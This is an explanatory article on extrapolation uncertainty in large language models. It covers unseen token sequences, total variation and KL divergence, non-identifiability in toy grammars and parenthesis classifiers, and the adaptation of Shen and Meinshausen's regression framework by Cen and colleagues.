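# Extrapolation uncertainty of large language models on token sequences unseen in training

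## What does it mean for a token sequence to be unseen?

Extrapolation uncertainty measures how far language models that agree perfectly on their training data can disagree about text that the data does not contain. The statisticians Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced the idea for regression, the fitting of a function to numerical measurements. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extended it to large language models in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*. A language model produces a prediction for any input, including strings that nobody has ever written. The prediction can be checked against the training data only if the input occurs there. For other inputs, it is unclear what, if anything, constrains the prediction.

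### Tokens and prefixes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, each with its own number. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, usually by byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. This method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text into a new token. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so the same text always produces the same tokens, even though other splits would spell it equally well. For example, the word "cat" with the space before it could be one token, or a space plus "cat", or a space plus "c" plus "at", but the tokenizer always produces the same one of these.

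A prefix is the sequence of tokens before the token to be predicted, and a prompt is a prefix that a user supplies. For every prefix, the model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Vänern is the largest lake in", after which a well-informed model should put nearly all the probability on "Sweden". To write a text, the model draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the prefix and predicts again, until it draws an end-of-text token.

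These one-step predictions also fix the probability of a whole text. Write $x_1, \dots, x_L$ for its tokens and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before $x_t$. Then

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

If three tokens have the probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 in turn, the sequence has the probability 0.01, their product. Conversely, the probability of a next token is the probability of the longer sequence divided by the probability of the prefix. This ratio is undefined when the prefix has probability zero.

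### Absent, impossible or merely improbable

"Unseen" can mean that the exact sequence is absent from the training data. Cen and colleagues use this sense when they define the training support as the set of prefixes that occur in the training data and treat anything outside it as unseen. Anyone can check whether a sequence is absent from an open corpus. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an index that counts the occurrences of any sequence in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average. However, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out, different punctuation, a curly quote or a moved line break makes a different token sequence, so an exact count understates how often a sentence appeared in training.

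A sequence can also be impossible, meaning that it has probability zero under the process that produced the data, so no corpus of any size would contain it. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy language in which every text consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The prefix "aab" can start a text in this language, but "abaa" cannot. Calculating the probability of each possible next token after "abaa" would require dividing zero by zero, so the process leaves these probabilities undefined. A model trained on the data still outputs next-token probabilities for "abaa".

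Human writing doesn't follow a strict grammar, so it is hard to name a string of characters that nobody could ever type. It is easier to identify token sequences that a tokenizer never produces. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, encodes the word "the" as token 1169. Tokens 83 ("t") and 258 ("he") spell the same word, but the tokenizer never produces a sequence that begins with those two. The model still gives such sequences some probability because the softmax, which turns its raw scores into probabilities, never returns exactly zero.

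Other unseen sequences have a tiny but positive probability, which Reizinger and colleagues consider the more realistic scenario. Suppose a certain sentence has one chance in $10^{20}$ of starting at any given position in a corpus. Among 33 trillion positions, it should appear about 0.0000003 times on average, so roughly one corpus in three million would contain it. Unlike "abaa" in the toy language, this sentence has a correct next-token distribution, which enough data would reveal. But any single corpus would almost certainly lack the sentence, just as it would lack an impossible one, so its absence doesn't show which kind it is.

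### How common are unseen sequences?

Almost all possible sequences of ten tokens are unseen in training. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, such sequences. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion ($3.3 \times 10^{13}$) training tokens for the larger of its two models. A ten-token sequence can start at no more than that many places, so the corpus covers at most about three in every $10^{34}$ possible sequences. Even for three-token sequences, there are almost four times as many possibilities as positions in the corpus. Current vocabularies are also larger than 50,000. *Motif 3* (2026), another technical report, compares tokenizers with vocabularies ranging from 129,280 tokens for DeepSeek-V4 to 262,144 for Google's Gemma-4. With DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary, the number of possible ten-token sequences rises to about $10^{51}$.

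This argument doesn't show how often real text is absent from the training corpus, which is what matters. Nearly all of those $10^{47}$ sequences are gibberish that no user will ever type. If people only ever used a few billion stock sentences, a corpus could contain every prompt they type and still miss almost all of the possible sequences.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured how often token sequences in new text are missing from the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens. They took 500 Reddit and scientific texts from after the Pile's collection date, cut each to its first 1,000 tokens, and searched the Pile for every token sequence in them. Only 5% of the two-token sequences were missing, compared with 98% of the ten-token sequences and 100% of the hundred-token sequences. For each position in the texts,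 they also measured the longest run of tokens ending there that appears in the Pile. These runs averaged 4.74 tokens, and the longest was 66.

Liu and colleagues found somewhat longer matches on the Pile's own validation text, with a median of 6 tokens and a mean of about 8, possibly because that text comes from the same sources as the corpus. Real text usually stops matching the corpus within a handful of words.

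A prompt of ordinary length contains many overlapping ten-token stretches, and if even one is missing from the training data, the whole prompt is unseen. Cen and colleagues assert in their introduction that a model in use almost never receives the exact prompts it was trained on, and these measurements support that claim. The Pile is about a hundred times smaller than DeepSeek's corpus, so the 98% would presumably be somewhat lower for a current corpus, but prompts of several hundred tokens would probably still be unseen.

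Some token sequences do recur. Merrill and colleagues found a 64-token passage of the Apache software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. Whole documents are also duplicated, and 2.4% of the validation texts they sampled matched training text for their full thousand tokens. Somebody who pastes in a licence, or types a very short and popular question, may well be inside the training support.

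An ordinary prompt is not necessarily hard just because it is unseen. A question that differs from a training sentence by one surname is absent from the training data, as is a page of random symbols, so extrapolation uncertainty also accounts for how far a sequence is from that data.

### Measuring disagreement between two predictions

To say that two models disagree about an unseen prefix, one needs a number for the difference between two next-token distributions. Take two models, A and B, and shrink the vocabulary to three tokens so that the arithmetic fits on a line. After "Vänern is the largest lake in" they give these probabilities:

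| Next token | Model A | Model B | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Europe | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Finland | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. An event here is any set of tokens, such as "Sweden" or "Sweden or Europe". For a finite vocabulary the distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

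$$\mathrm{TV}(A,B)=\tfrac12\,(0.2+0+0.2)=0.2.$$

The two distributions give the event "Sweden" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, a difference of 0.2. The probabilities of "Sweden or Europe", 0.9 and 0.7, also differ by 0.2. No event has a larger difference, so the distance between the distributions is 0.2. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no tokens in common.

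The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with weights from the first distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)=\sum_x A(x)\log_2\frac{A(x)}{B(x)}=0.7\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.3}\approx 0.3398-0.1585=0.1813 \text{ bits}.$$

Swapping A and B gives about 0.233 bits, so the KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. It also has no upper limit. If model B assigned 0.8 to "Sweden", 0.2 to "Europe" and 0 to "Finland", the total variation distance would fall to 0.1, but the KL divergence from A to B would be infinite.

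Standard maximum-likelihood training amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the distribution of the training text and the model's. Over whole texts, that divergence weights the disagreement after each prefix by the prefix's probability in the data. A disagreement of 20 bits after a prefix of probability $10^{-20}$ adds $2 \times 10^{-19}$ bits to the total. A disagreement after a prefix of probability zero adds nothing, so a model can fit the data perfectly and predict anything after such a prefix, as Reizinger and colleagues stress. The total variation distance at one chosen prefix involves no such weighting. Cen and colleagues base their measure on it, though they note that other distances between distributions could be used instead.

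### Three sources of uncertainty

Even a perfect model would have some uncertainty, because several continuations can be acceptable. Ahdritz and colleagues contrast their lake question with the bare prefix "Vänern is", which has many natural continuations. A model would be right to spread its probability over a dozen tokens here. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more data does not reduce it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) compares it to a fair coin toss, where no amount of extra information improves a prediction beyond 50%.

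Other uncertainty comes from the finite size of the sample. Suppose "Sweden" follows a certain prefix 90% of the time in the process that produces text, and the prefix occurs four times in the training data. Simple counting can only give an estimate of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points. With 400 occurrences, the standard error drops to 1.5 points.

The counting estimate is undefined when the prefix never occurs in the corpus. It divides the number of times the prefix occurs with "Sweden" after it by the number of times the prefix occurs, and both are zero. Liu and colleagues handle this by dropping tokens from the front of the prefix until the remainder occurs in the corpus, then using the counts for the remainder. This choice is sensible, but the training data don't determine it. Another rule could give all 50,000 tokens of a vocabulary the same probability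 whenever a prefix is unseen. The two rules give identical probabilities for every prefix in the corpus. But if the longest ending of an unseen prefix that occurs in the corpus is always followed there by "Sweden", the first rule gives "Sweden" a probability of 1 and the second gives it 1 in 50,000, for a total variation distance of 0.99998. The second rule is clearly unreasonable, but its fit to the training data doesn't show that.

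The usual vocabulary has no separate word for extrapolation uncertainty. Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty, which covers everything due to a lack of knowledge. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) classes both prompts outside the training distribution and subjects on which the model had too little exposure as epistemic, and it also calls the two-way split too crude for language models. This matters here because more text from the same source reduces sampling error at a predictable rate, but no amount of it is enough to decide between two rules for continuing an impossible prefix. For a sufficiently improbable prefix, deciding would take more text than anyone will ever have.

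Extrapolation uncertainty concerns only this disagreement between models that fit the training data equally well. It is therefore a property of a class of models, and a single model's confidence is a poor guide to it. For example, one model might put all its probability on "Sweden" after some unseen prefix, while another that fits the training data equally well puts all its probability on "Finland". Each prediction looks certain on its own, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1.

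## Why does the training data not settle what a model predicts elsewhere?

A language model's training loss is the average of $-\log q(\text{next token}\mid\text{prefix})$ over the prefixes in the training data, where $q$ is the model's probability. Predictions after other prefixes don't enter this average, so changing them doesn't change the loss. The test loss uses fresh text from the same source, so it covers some prefixes that the training data lacked, but not those the source never produces. Earlier theory mostly asked whether a model that fits its training data also does well on fresh text. Reizinger and colleagues assume that it does, and point out that models with the lowest possible test loss can still differ from each other because that loss omits some prefixes.

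### Two rules and a broken prompt

The toy language, written $a^n b^n$, has two rules: each string has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The impossible prompt "abaa" already breaks the rule about order. Adding "bb" and stopping would still satisfy the rule about equal numbers, because "abaabb" has three of each letter.

Now imagine two models that both reproduce the language perfectly. After "abaa", one adds "bb" and stops, while the other keeps writing a's until it runs out of room. Written out, the KL divergence between the data distribution $p$ and a model $q$ is

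$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s} p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the prefixes $s$ that can occur, so it is zero for both models. More data doesn't help, because every further string would again have the form $a^n b^n$.

A property is non-identifiable if models that differ in it can fit the data equally well. Reizinger and colleagues call the case of "abaa" functional non-identifiability, meaning that the probabilities of whole texts do not determine every next-token distribution.

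*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies a related philosophical problem, from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, to language models. Suppose somebody has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past sums fit addition, but they equally fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The past sums therefore don't determine whether 68 plus 57 should be 125 or 5. Barman and colleagues argue that even if a trained model has a definite disposition, since its weights produce some answer, the past sums cannot show whether it is a disposition to add or to "quadd". Passing a test on somewhat larger numbers only adds more past sums, which have the same limitation.

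### What trained transformers did

The argument so far shows only that badly behaved models are possible. A real network uses the same weights for every prefix, so fitting $a^n b^n$ might also determine what it predicts after "abaa". Reizinger and colleagues tested this with a small transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They trained it on all 128 strings of the language up to 256 letters long, then tested it on all 256 possible eight-letter prompts. Only five of these prompts, from "aaaaaaaa" to "aaaabbbb", have a grammatical completion.

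On the other 251, they checked whether the completed string had equal numbers of a's and b's. An untrained network's strings never did. After ordinary training, the transformer's strings did 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds (the numbers that set a network's starting weights).

They also trained two variants with an additional loss term on completions of ungrammatical prompts. One variant was trained on helpful completions, which made the letter counts equal, and the other on poisoned completions, which left one extra letter.

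| Training | Validation loss | Equal numbers, average | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| With poisoned data | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| With helpful data | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses differ slightly, and the helpful variant has the lowest. But the ordinary and poisoned models' losses differ by only 0.0008, less than the standard deviation of 0.0011 between ordinary runs, even though the ordinary model keeps the rule almost half the time and the poisoned model never does. This transformer can clearly behave very differently after "abaa" at practically the same loss. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) later used such prompts to compare architectures.

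More worryingly, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that ordinary training produces such differences without anyone poisoning the model. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Every valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every invalid one failed both conditions. A model could therefore fit the training labels by learning either to count parentheses or to check the nesting.

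All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of this kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every such string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 judged the strings by the first symbol alone. That method would mislabel half of the invalid familiar strings, so these models can't have been using it there. Most of the others fell between the counting and nesting rules.

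The number of layers affected the rejection rate, and so did weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. But in the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the training examples moved the rate by more than 90 percentage points.

These classifiers had at most about 150,000 parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has. But Li and colleagues saw a similar split in 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the main clause's auxiliary, so moving the first auxiliary to the front gave the same question as moving the main clause's. Given a sentence such as "the dog that can bark will run", some models would move "can" and others "will".

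### Does a softmax repair this?

The softmax never returns exactly zero, so a real language model gives even "abaa" some positive probability, and its whole-text probabilities determine its predictions after "abaa". This doesn't restore identifiability, because the formula above weights each prefix by its probability in the data, which the softmax doesn't affect. If the source never produces "abaa", changing a softmax model's predictions there leaves the loss unchanged.

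The objection works only if the source gives every sequence a positive probability. This may be true of human writing, and it is true of text sampled from another softmax model without a cut-off for unlikely tokens. With infinite data from such a source, only one set of next-token distributions reaches the minimum loss. Reizinger and colleagues accept this and respond with a weaker notion, ε-non-identifiability. A property of $p$ is ε-non-identifiable if some distribution $q$ lacks it even though $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$, for a small ε.

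Suppose a prefix has probability $10^{-9}$ and two models differ there by 10 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). That is an enormous disagreement. If one model is certain of the next token, the other gives that token a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. The effect on the loss is

$$10^{-9}\times 10 = 10^{-8}\ \text{nats}.$$

In the $a^n b^n$ experiment, the loss varied by about 0.001 between training runs with different seeds. A model would have to be this wrong after about a hundred thousand such prefixes to raise the loss by that much.

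### In-context learning as a test case

Reizinger and colleagues proved a result of this kind for in-context learning, which is learning a task from examples in the prompt. For example, given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American, Curie was", a model should answer with a nationality. The proof starts from a 2022 theorem by Xie and colleagues, which assumes that a mixture of hidden Markov models generates the training documents. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Here, a hidden "concept", such as nationality, determines the probability of each move. Xie and colleagues showed that, under some further assumptions, a perfect model of these documents gives the right answer once the prompt contains enough examples.

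Reizinger and colleagues then construct a distribution $q_n$ that equals the perfect model everywhere except after prompts with $n$ examples. After those prompts, $q_n$ averages the probabilities of the two leading answers, then moves a little probability to the runner-up. If "Polish" had 0.6 and "French" had 0.3, they might become 0.449 and 0.451, so the top answer is now wrong. This change raises the expected loss by at most about $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, per prompt. The increase affects the average training loss only in proportion to how often a random training document has the form of such a prompt, with a separator token at regular intervals.

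The proof assumes that only special hidden states emit the separator, and that under every concept except the prompt's own, the chance of moving into one of these states stays below some constant $c<1$. The probability of the whole pattern of $n$ examples is then at most $c^n$. With $c=0.5$ and 30 examples, a wrong answer adds less than $10^{-9}$ nats to the model's total loss. For any $ε>0$, a model can therefore be within ε of perfect and still get the answer wrong on a long enough prompt.

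The theorem only constructs a separate $q_n$ for each number of examples, and it doesn't show that training would ever find one. I also expect real text to constrain a model's predictions on in-context prompts more than the theorem's documents do, because the web has many lists, quizzes and tables that look like such prompts.

In practice, models learn in context even when their loss is only close to the minimum. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, meaning whatever in the architecture and training makes one model that fits the data more likely to result than another.

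Two models that give exactly the same probabilities have, under a mild condition, internal representations that match up to a linear transformation. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that this match can fail badly when the KL divergence between the models is tiny but not zero. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes ε-non-identifiability as the same failure, extended from representations to other properties of language models. Nielsen and colleagues also define a different distance, based on log-probabilities, for which closeness does guarantee similar representations. Part of the problem is therefore that the KL divergence gives so little weight to improbable outcomes.

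### Do larger models differ at equal loss?

The best evidence against worrying about this comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 6,000 saved models to compare the loss on general text with the loss on nine benchmarks of common sense and knowledge. The relationship between the two changed a lot when the training data changed, but barely changed between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a quite different design. Models with the same data and similar training loss had closely matched benchmark losses.

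This is consistent with the non-identifiability argument, which is only that other models with the same loss exist. It suggests that the usual training recipes rarely produce those models, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases. Averages over benchmarks can also hide large disagreements on single prompts.

Deliberately changing the inductive bias can make models with equal loss perform differently on other tasks. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 24 layers and a billion parameters on the Pile. For some models, they added a penalty that pushed successive blocks of layers towards the same weights. The ordinary model and one penalised in blocks of six layers both reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) of 7.40. On simple reasoning tasks,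 such as following a chain of variable assignments, the ordinary model scored 47.5% and the penalised one 55.8%. On questions that test memorised facts, they scored 11.2% and 12.0% respectively. A model with a weaker penalty and blocks of four layers had a perplexity of 7.41 but scored 42.5% on the reasoning tasks, lower than the ordinary model.

### What a low test loss can certify

Most long prefixes in a test set are themselves absent from the training data, so a low test loss is good evidence about ordinary unseen text, on average. For a single prefix $s$, the formula for the KL divergence gives a limit. If the total divergence is at most ε, then

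$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p(s)}.$$

If ε = 0.001 nats and a prefix begins one text in a hundred, the divergence at that prefix is at most 0.1 nats, so the total variation distance is below about 0.23. For a prefix of probability $10^{-9}$, the limit is a million nats, which rules out practically nothing, and for "abaa" there is no limit.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude in *You Are What You Eat* that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed general systems, because models that perform equally well in training can compute their answers differently. They want a theory of how data shapes a network's internal structure. Li and colleagues give a small example of what internal evidence can add. Among their 180 models with two or three layers, they looked for a particular pattern in how the network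 weighted the symbols of familiar strings. Of the models with this pattern, 96% rejected most of the wrongly ordered strings, but about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings lacked the pattern.

Benchmark results show that the training data strongly affects predictions on unseen sequences. The data rules out models that do not fit it, and inductive bias determines which of the remaining models training produces. The transformer that balanced its letter counts after "abaa" was trained only on strings with equal numbers of each letter, but its loss did not reward it for doing the same after a prompt that broke the pattern of those strings. Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive bias to a prior distribution over models, since among models that fit equally well, training reaches some more often than others. Cen and colleagues instead quantify how much the models that fit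 can disagree.

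## How is extrapolation uncertainty defined?

Cen and colleagues adapted their measure of extrapolation uncertainty from regression, where the inputs are numbers and extrapolation is easier to picture. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) fitted several kinds of model to data from a cubic curve with inputs between −2 and 2, then extended the models beyond that range. Linear regression continued in a straight line. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted a constant. A neural network fitted the data almost perfectly within the range, but its predictions outside it were arbitrary. The data don't rule out such predictions, so only assumptions about the curve can limit them.

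### Functions that agree on the data

Let $\mathcal X$ be the training support, which here means the set of training inputs, and let $d(x,\mathcal X)$ be the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest of them. Shen and Meinshausen's functional extrapolation uncertainty of a class $\mathcal F$ of functions is the largest gap between two of its members that agree on the data:

$$\mathcal U_{\mathcal F}(\delta)=\sup\big\{\,|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\;:\;f_1,f_2\in\mathcal F\text{ agree on }\mathcal X\text{ and }d(x,\mathcal X)\le\delta\,\big\}.$$

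Here "sup" (supremum) means the maximum, or the limit the values approach if they never reach it. Extrapolation uncertainty is the largest gap, at any input within δ of the data, between any two functions in the class that agree at all the training inputs.

The uncertainty depends heavily on the function class. If the class is straight lines, two different training points determine the line, so any two lines that agree on the data agree everywhere and the uncertainty is 0. With several input variables, the uncertainty of a linear model is 0 only if the training points also vary in every direction. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) gives a three-dimensional example where all the training points lie in one plane, so a linear model fitted to them can't extrapolate to a point outside it.

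A function is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved. Suppose two such functions agree at the nearest training input. At a distance δ from that input, one can have risen by $L\delta$ and the other fallen by $L\delta$, so the uncertainty is $2L\delta$, or 12 when L = 3 and δ = 2. If the functions also cannot decrease, the largest gap is between one that stays flat and one that rises by $L\delta$, which halves the uncertainty to 6.

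For increasing functions with no limit on their slope, the uncertainty is infinite because such a function can rise by any amount just past the last training input. Between two training inputs, its value must lie between the two known values.

### Noise before and after the function

Measurements are noisy, so the same input can produce different responses. In Shen and Meinshausen's distributional definition, a model therefore assigns each input a distribution of responses. Two models agree on the data only if their distributions match at every training input. A distance between distributions replaces the gap $|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|$. Fewer pairs of models match in their whole distributions than in their averages alone, so the uncertainty can be lower.

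Whether it is lower depends on where the noise enters. Most regression models add the noise η to the output of a function g, which Shen and Meinshausen call post-additive noise. They propose adding it to the input instead, as pre-additive noise:

$$\text{post-additive: } Y=g(X)+\eta,\qquad\qquad \text{pre-additive: } Y=g(X+\eta).$$

Suppose the training inputs stop at 2, g is increasing, and the 90th percentile of the noise is 1. With post-additive noise, every response at the input 2 is $g(2)$ plus noise, so the 90th percentile of the responses is $g(2)+1$, and none of them depends on g beyond 2. With pre-additive noise, the 90th percentile is $g(3)$, so the responses at the edge of the data contain information about g beyond the training inputs. Fitting only the average response would lose this information, because the average mixes $g(3)$ with the values of g at many other points.

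To read off $g(3)$, one has to know that the 90th percentile of the noise is 1, and it turns out that the data determine this too. Suppose two pre-additive models, with increasing functions $g_1$ and $g_2$, give the same distribution of responses at every training input. Write $h_1(u)$ and $h_2(u)$ for the quantiles of their noise, so that $h_1(0.9)$ is the 90th percentile. Increasing functions preserve order, so the quantiles of the responses match as well:

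$$g_1(x+h_1(u))=g_2(x+h_2(u)).$$

Differentiating with respect to x shows that $g_1$ and $g_2$ have the same slope at these two points. Differentiating with respect to u gives the same slopes multiplied by $h_1'(u)$ and $h_2'(u)$, so $h_1'(u)=h_2'(u)$. If both noises have median 0, then $h_1=h_2$, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ agree at every point that a training input plus noise can reach. Shen and Meinshausen's proof is longer because their pre-additive class also allows a linear term, $\beta X$.

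Their Theorem 1 assumes one numerical input and continuous noise that is independent of the input, has median 0 and is unbounded in both directions. Every g in the class must be twice differentiable and either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. Under these assumptions, the pre-additive class has an uncertainty of 0 at every distance, while the post-additive class has infinite uncertainty. A post-additive class is extrapolable only if its functions are already extrapolable, as straight lines are.

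Unbounded noise is a strong assumption, since the noise in any finite data set has a largest value. If the noise never exceeds $\eta_{\max}$ and the training inputs stop at $x_{\max}$, Shen and Meinshausen's Theorem 2 guarantees recovery of g only up to $x_{\max}+\eta_{\max}$. A larger $\eta_{\max}$ therefore allows extrapolation over a longer range. For increasing L-Lipschitz functions, the uncertainty about the median response at a distance δ beyond $x_{\max}$ is 0 if δ is at most $\eta_{\max}$ and $L(\delta-\eta_{\max})$ otherwise. With L = 3, δ = 2 and $\eta_{\max}$ = 1.5, the uncertainty is 1.5, compared with 6 for a method that fits only the median.

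Real data may also violate the assumption of pre-additive noise. Shen and Meinshausen tested engression, their method for fitting the whole distribution with a neural network, on 590 splits of real data sets where all the test inputs lay outside the training range. Its squared error was more than 30% above that of the best method in 14% of the splits, compared with 60% for networks trained by least squares and 34% for linear regression. For nearly every pair of variables, they predicted each variable from the other, and pre-additive noise can't hold exactly in both directions unless the relationship is linear. The method therefore seems to tolerate some violation of its assumptions.

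Later papers extended the idea to other kinds of data. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) treats several inputs that affect each other. With pre-additive noise, data that vary one input at a time can determine the responses to combinations of inputs, which they can't do in the classical models with post-additive noise. In *ANGLE*, Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) adapted both kinds of model to responses that are angles, such as wind directions. They found that assuming smooth functions is enough for ordinary prediction, but extrapolation needs stronger assumptions.

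### The definition for language models

Cen and colleagues point out that an ordinary language model resembles the post-additive case, because its only randomness is in drawing the next token after it has processed the prefix. Their counterpart to pre-additive noise is a perturber, which randomly replaces a prefix with a similar one before the model predicts the next token. The definition of extrapolation uncertainty still applies, because it requires only a distance between inputs and a distance between predictions, but Theorem 1 doesn't carry over directly, because token numbers are arbitrary labels and a function of them can't meaningfully be called increasing.

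Let $\mathcal S$ be the training support, now a set of prefixes, and let $\mathcal P$ be a class of language models. Cen and colleagues define

$$\mathcal U_{\mathcal P}(\delta)=\sup_{s':\,d(s',\mathcal S)\le\delta}\ \ \sup_{\substack{q,r\in\mathcal P\\ \mathrm{TV}(q(\cdot\mid s),\,r(\cdot\mid s))=0\\ \text{for all }s\in\mathcal S}}\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid s'),\,r(\cdot\mid s')\big).$$

The inner supremum covers all pairs of models, q and r, that give identical next-token distributions after every training prefix. It is the furthest such a pair can disagree after $s'$, in total variation distance. The outer supremum is taken over all prefixes $s'$ within δ of the training support. To measure δ, Cen and colleagues pad all sequences to the same length and suggest the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences have different tokens. Some other distances place paraphrases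 closer together.

The uncertainty is always 0 at δ = 0, because a prefix at distance 0 is itself a training prefix. It never decreases as δ grows, since a larger δ only adds prefixes to the search. It never exceeds 1, so a value of 1 means what an infinite value means in regression. Because there are finitely many sequences of a fixed length, there are finitely many possible distances, and the uncertainty changes only in jumps. With the Hamming distance, the jumps can occur only at whole numbers, so the value at δ = 1.9 is the same as at δ = 1.

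Cen and colleagues call the value at a finite δ > 0 the local extrapolation uncertainty, and its limit as δ grows the global extrapolation uncertainty. The global uncertainty covers every possible sequence, including gibberish, so a class can have a global uncertainty of 1 and still be well determined near its training data. A class is extrapolable if its global uncertainty is 0.

### A three-token example

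In a small example, the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and each prefix has two tokens. The class contains every model whose prediction depends only on the last token of the prefix. Such a model consists of three next-token distributions, one for each possible last token, with no restrictions on them. The training prefixes are "aa" and "ab".

| Prefix | Substitutions from nearest training prefix | Largest possible disagreement |
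|---|---|---|
| aa, ab | 0 | 0 |
| ba, bb, ca, cb | 1 | 0 |
| ac | 1 | 1 |
| bc, cc | 2 | 1 |

Two models that agree after "aa" have the same distribution for the last token a, so they must also agree after "ba". The training data completely determine the prediction there, although "ba" is unseen. No training prefix ends in c, however. After "ac", one model can be certain that the next token is a while another is certain that it is b, for a total variation distance of 1. (A softmax model can't be completely certain, but the distance can come as close to 1 as desired.)

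Both "ba" and "ac" are one substitution away from the training data. The uncertainty at distance 1 is the larger of their disagreements, which is 1, even though four of the five prefixes at that distance are fully determined.

Adding a single training prefix that ends in c, such as "cc", would make this class extrapolable. For a class whose models can use both tokens freely, adding "cc" would help predict only what follows "cc" itself, and even the continuation of "ba" would be undetermined. The last section's prompt "abaa" is one substitution away from a possible prefix, "aaaa". A class that contains both models described there, one continuing the prompt with b and the other with a, therefore has an uncertainty of 1 at distance 1.

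More training data cannot increase the disagreement after any given prefix, but it can increase the local uncertainty at a given δ. Suppose the models in some class differ only after "bb", where they can disagree completely. If "aa" is the only training prefix, "bb" is two substitutions away and the local uncertainty at δ = 1 is 0. Adding "ab" puts "bb" one substitution from a training prefix, and the local uncertainty at δ = 1 rises to 1. Comparing two corpora at the same δ can therefore be misleading, since δ measures distance from a different set of prefixes in each.

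### A bound for models that change slowly

The Lipschitz example from regression has a close counterpart here. Suppose that substituting one token changes the next-token distribution of every model in the class by at most λ in total variation distance. Let $s'$ be an unseen prefix and $s$ a training prefix at most δ substitutions away. By the triangle inequality, two models q and r that agree on the training support satisfy

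$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid s'),r(\cdot\mid s')\big)\le{}&\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid s'),q(\cdot\mid s)\big)+\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid s),r(\cdot\mid s)\big)\\&+\mathrm{TV}\big(r(\cdot\mid s),r(\cdot\mid s')\big)\le\lambda\delta+0+\lambda\delta.\end{aligned}$$

Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so

$$\mathcal U_{\mathcal P}(\delta)\le\min(1,\,2\lambda\delta).$$

With λ = 0.05, models that agree on the training data can differ by at most 0.3 on a prefix three substitutions away from it. At ten substitutions the bound reaches 1, so it no longer limits how much the models can differ. The bound can also be very loose. In the three-token example, changing the last token can change the prediction completely, so λ is 1 and the bound is 1 for every unseen prefix, even "ba", where the models can't disagree.

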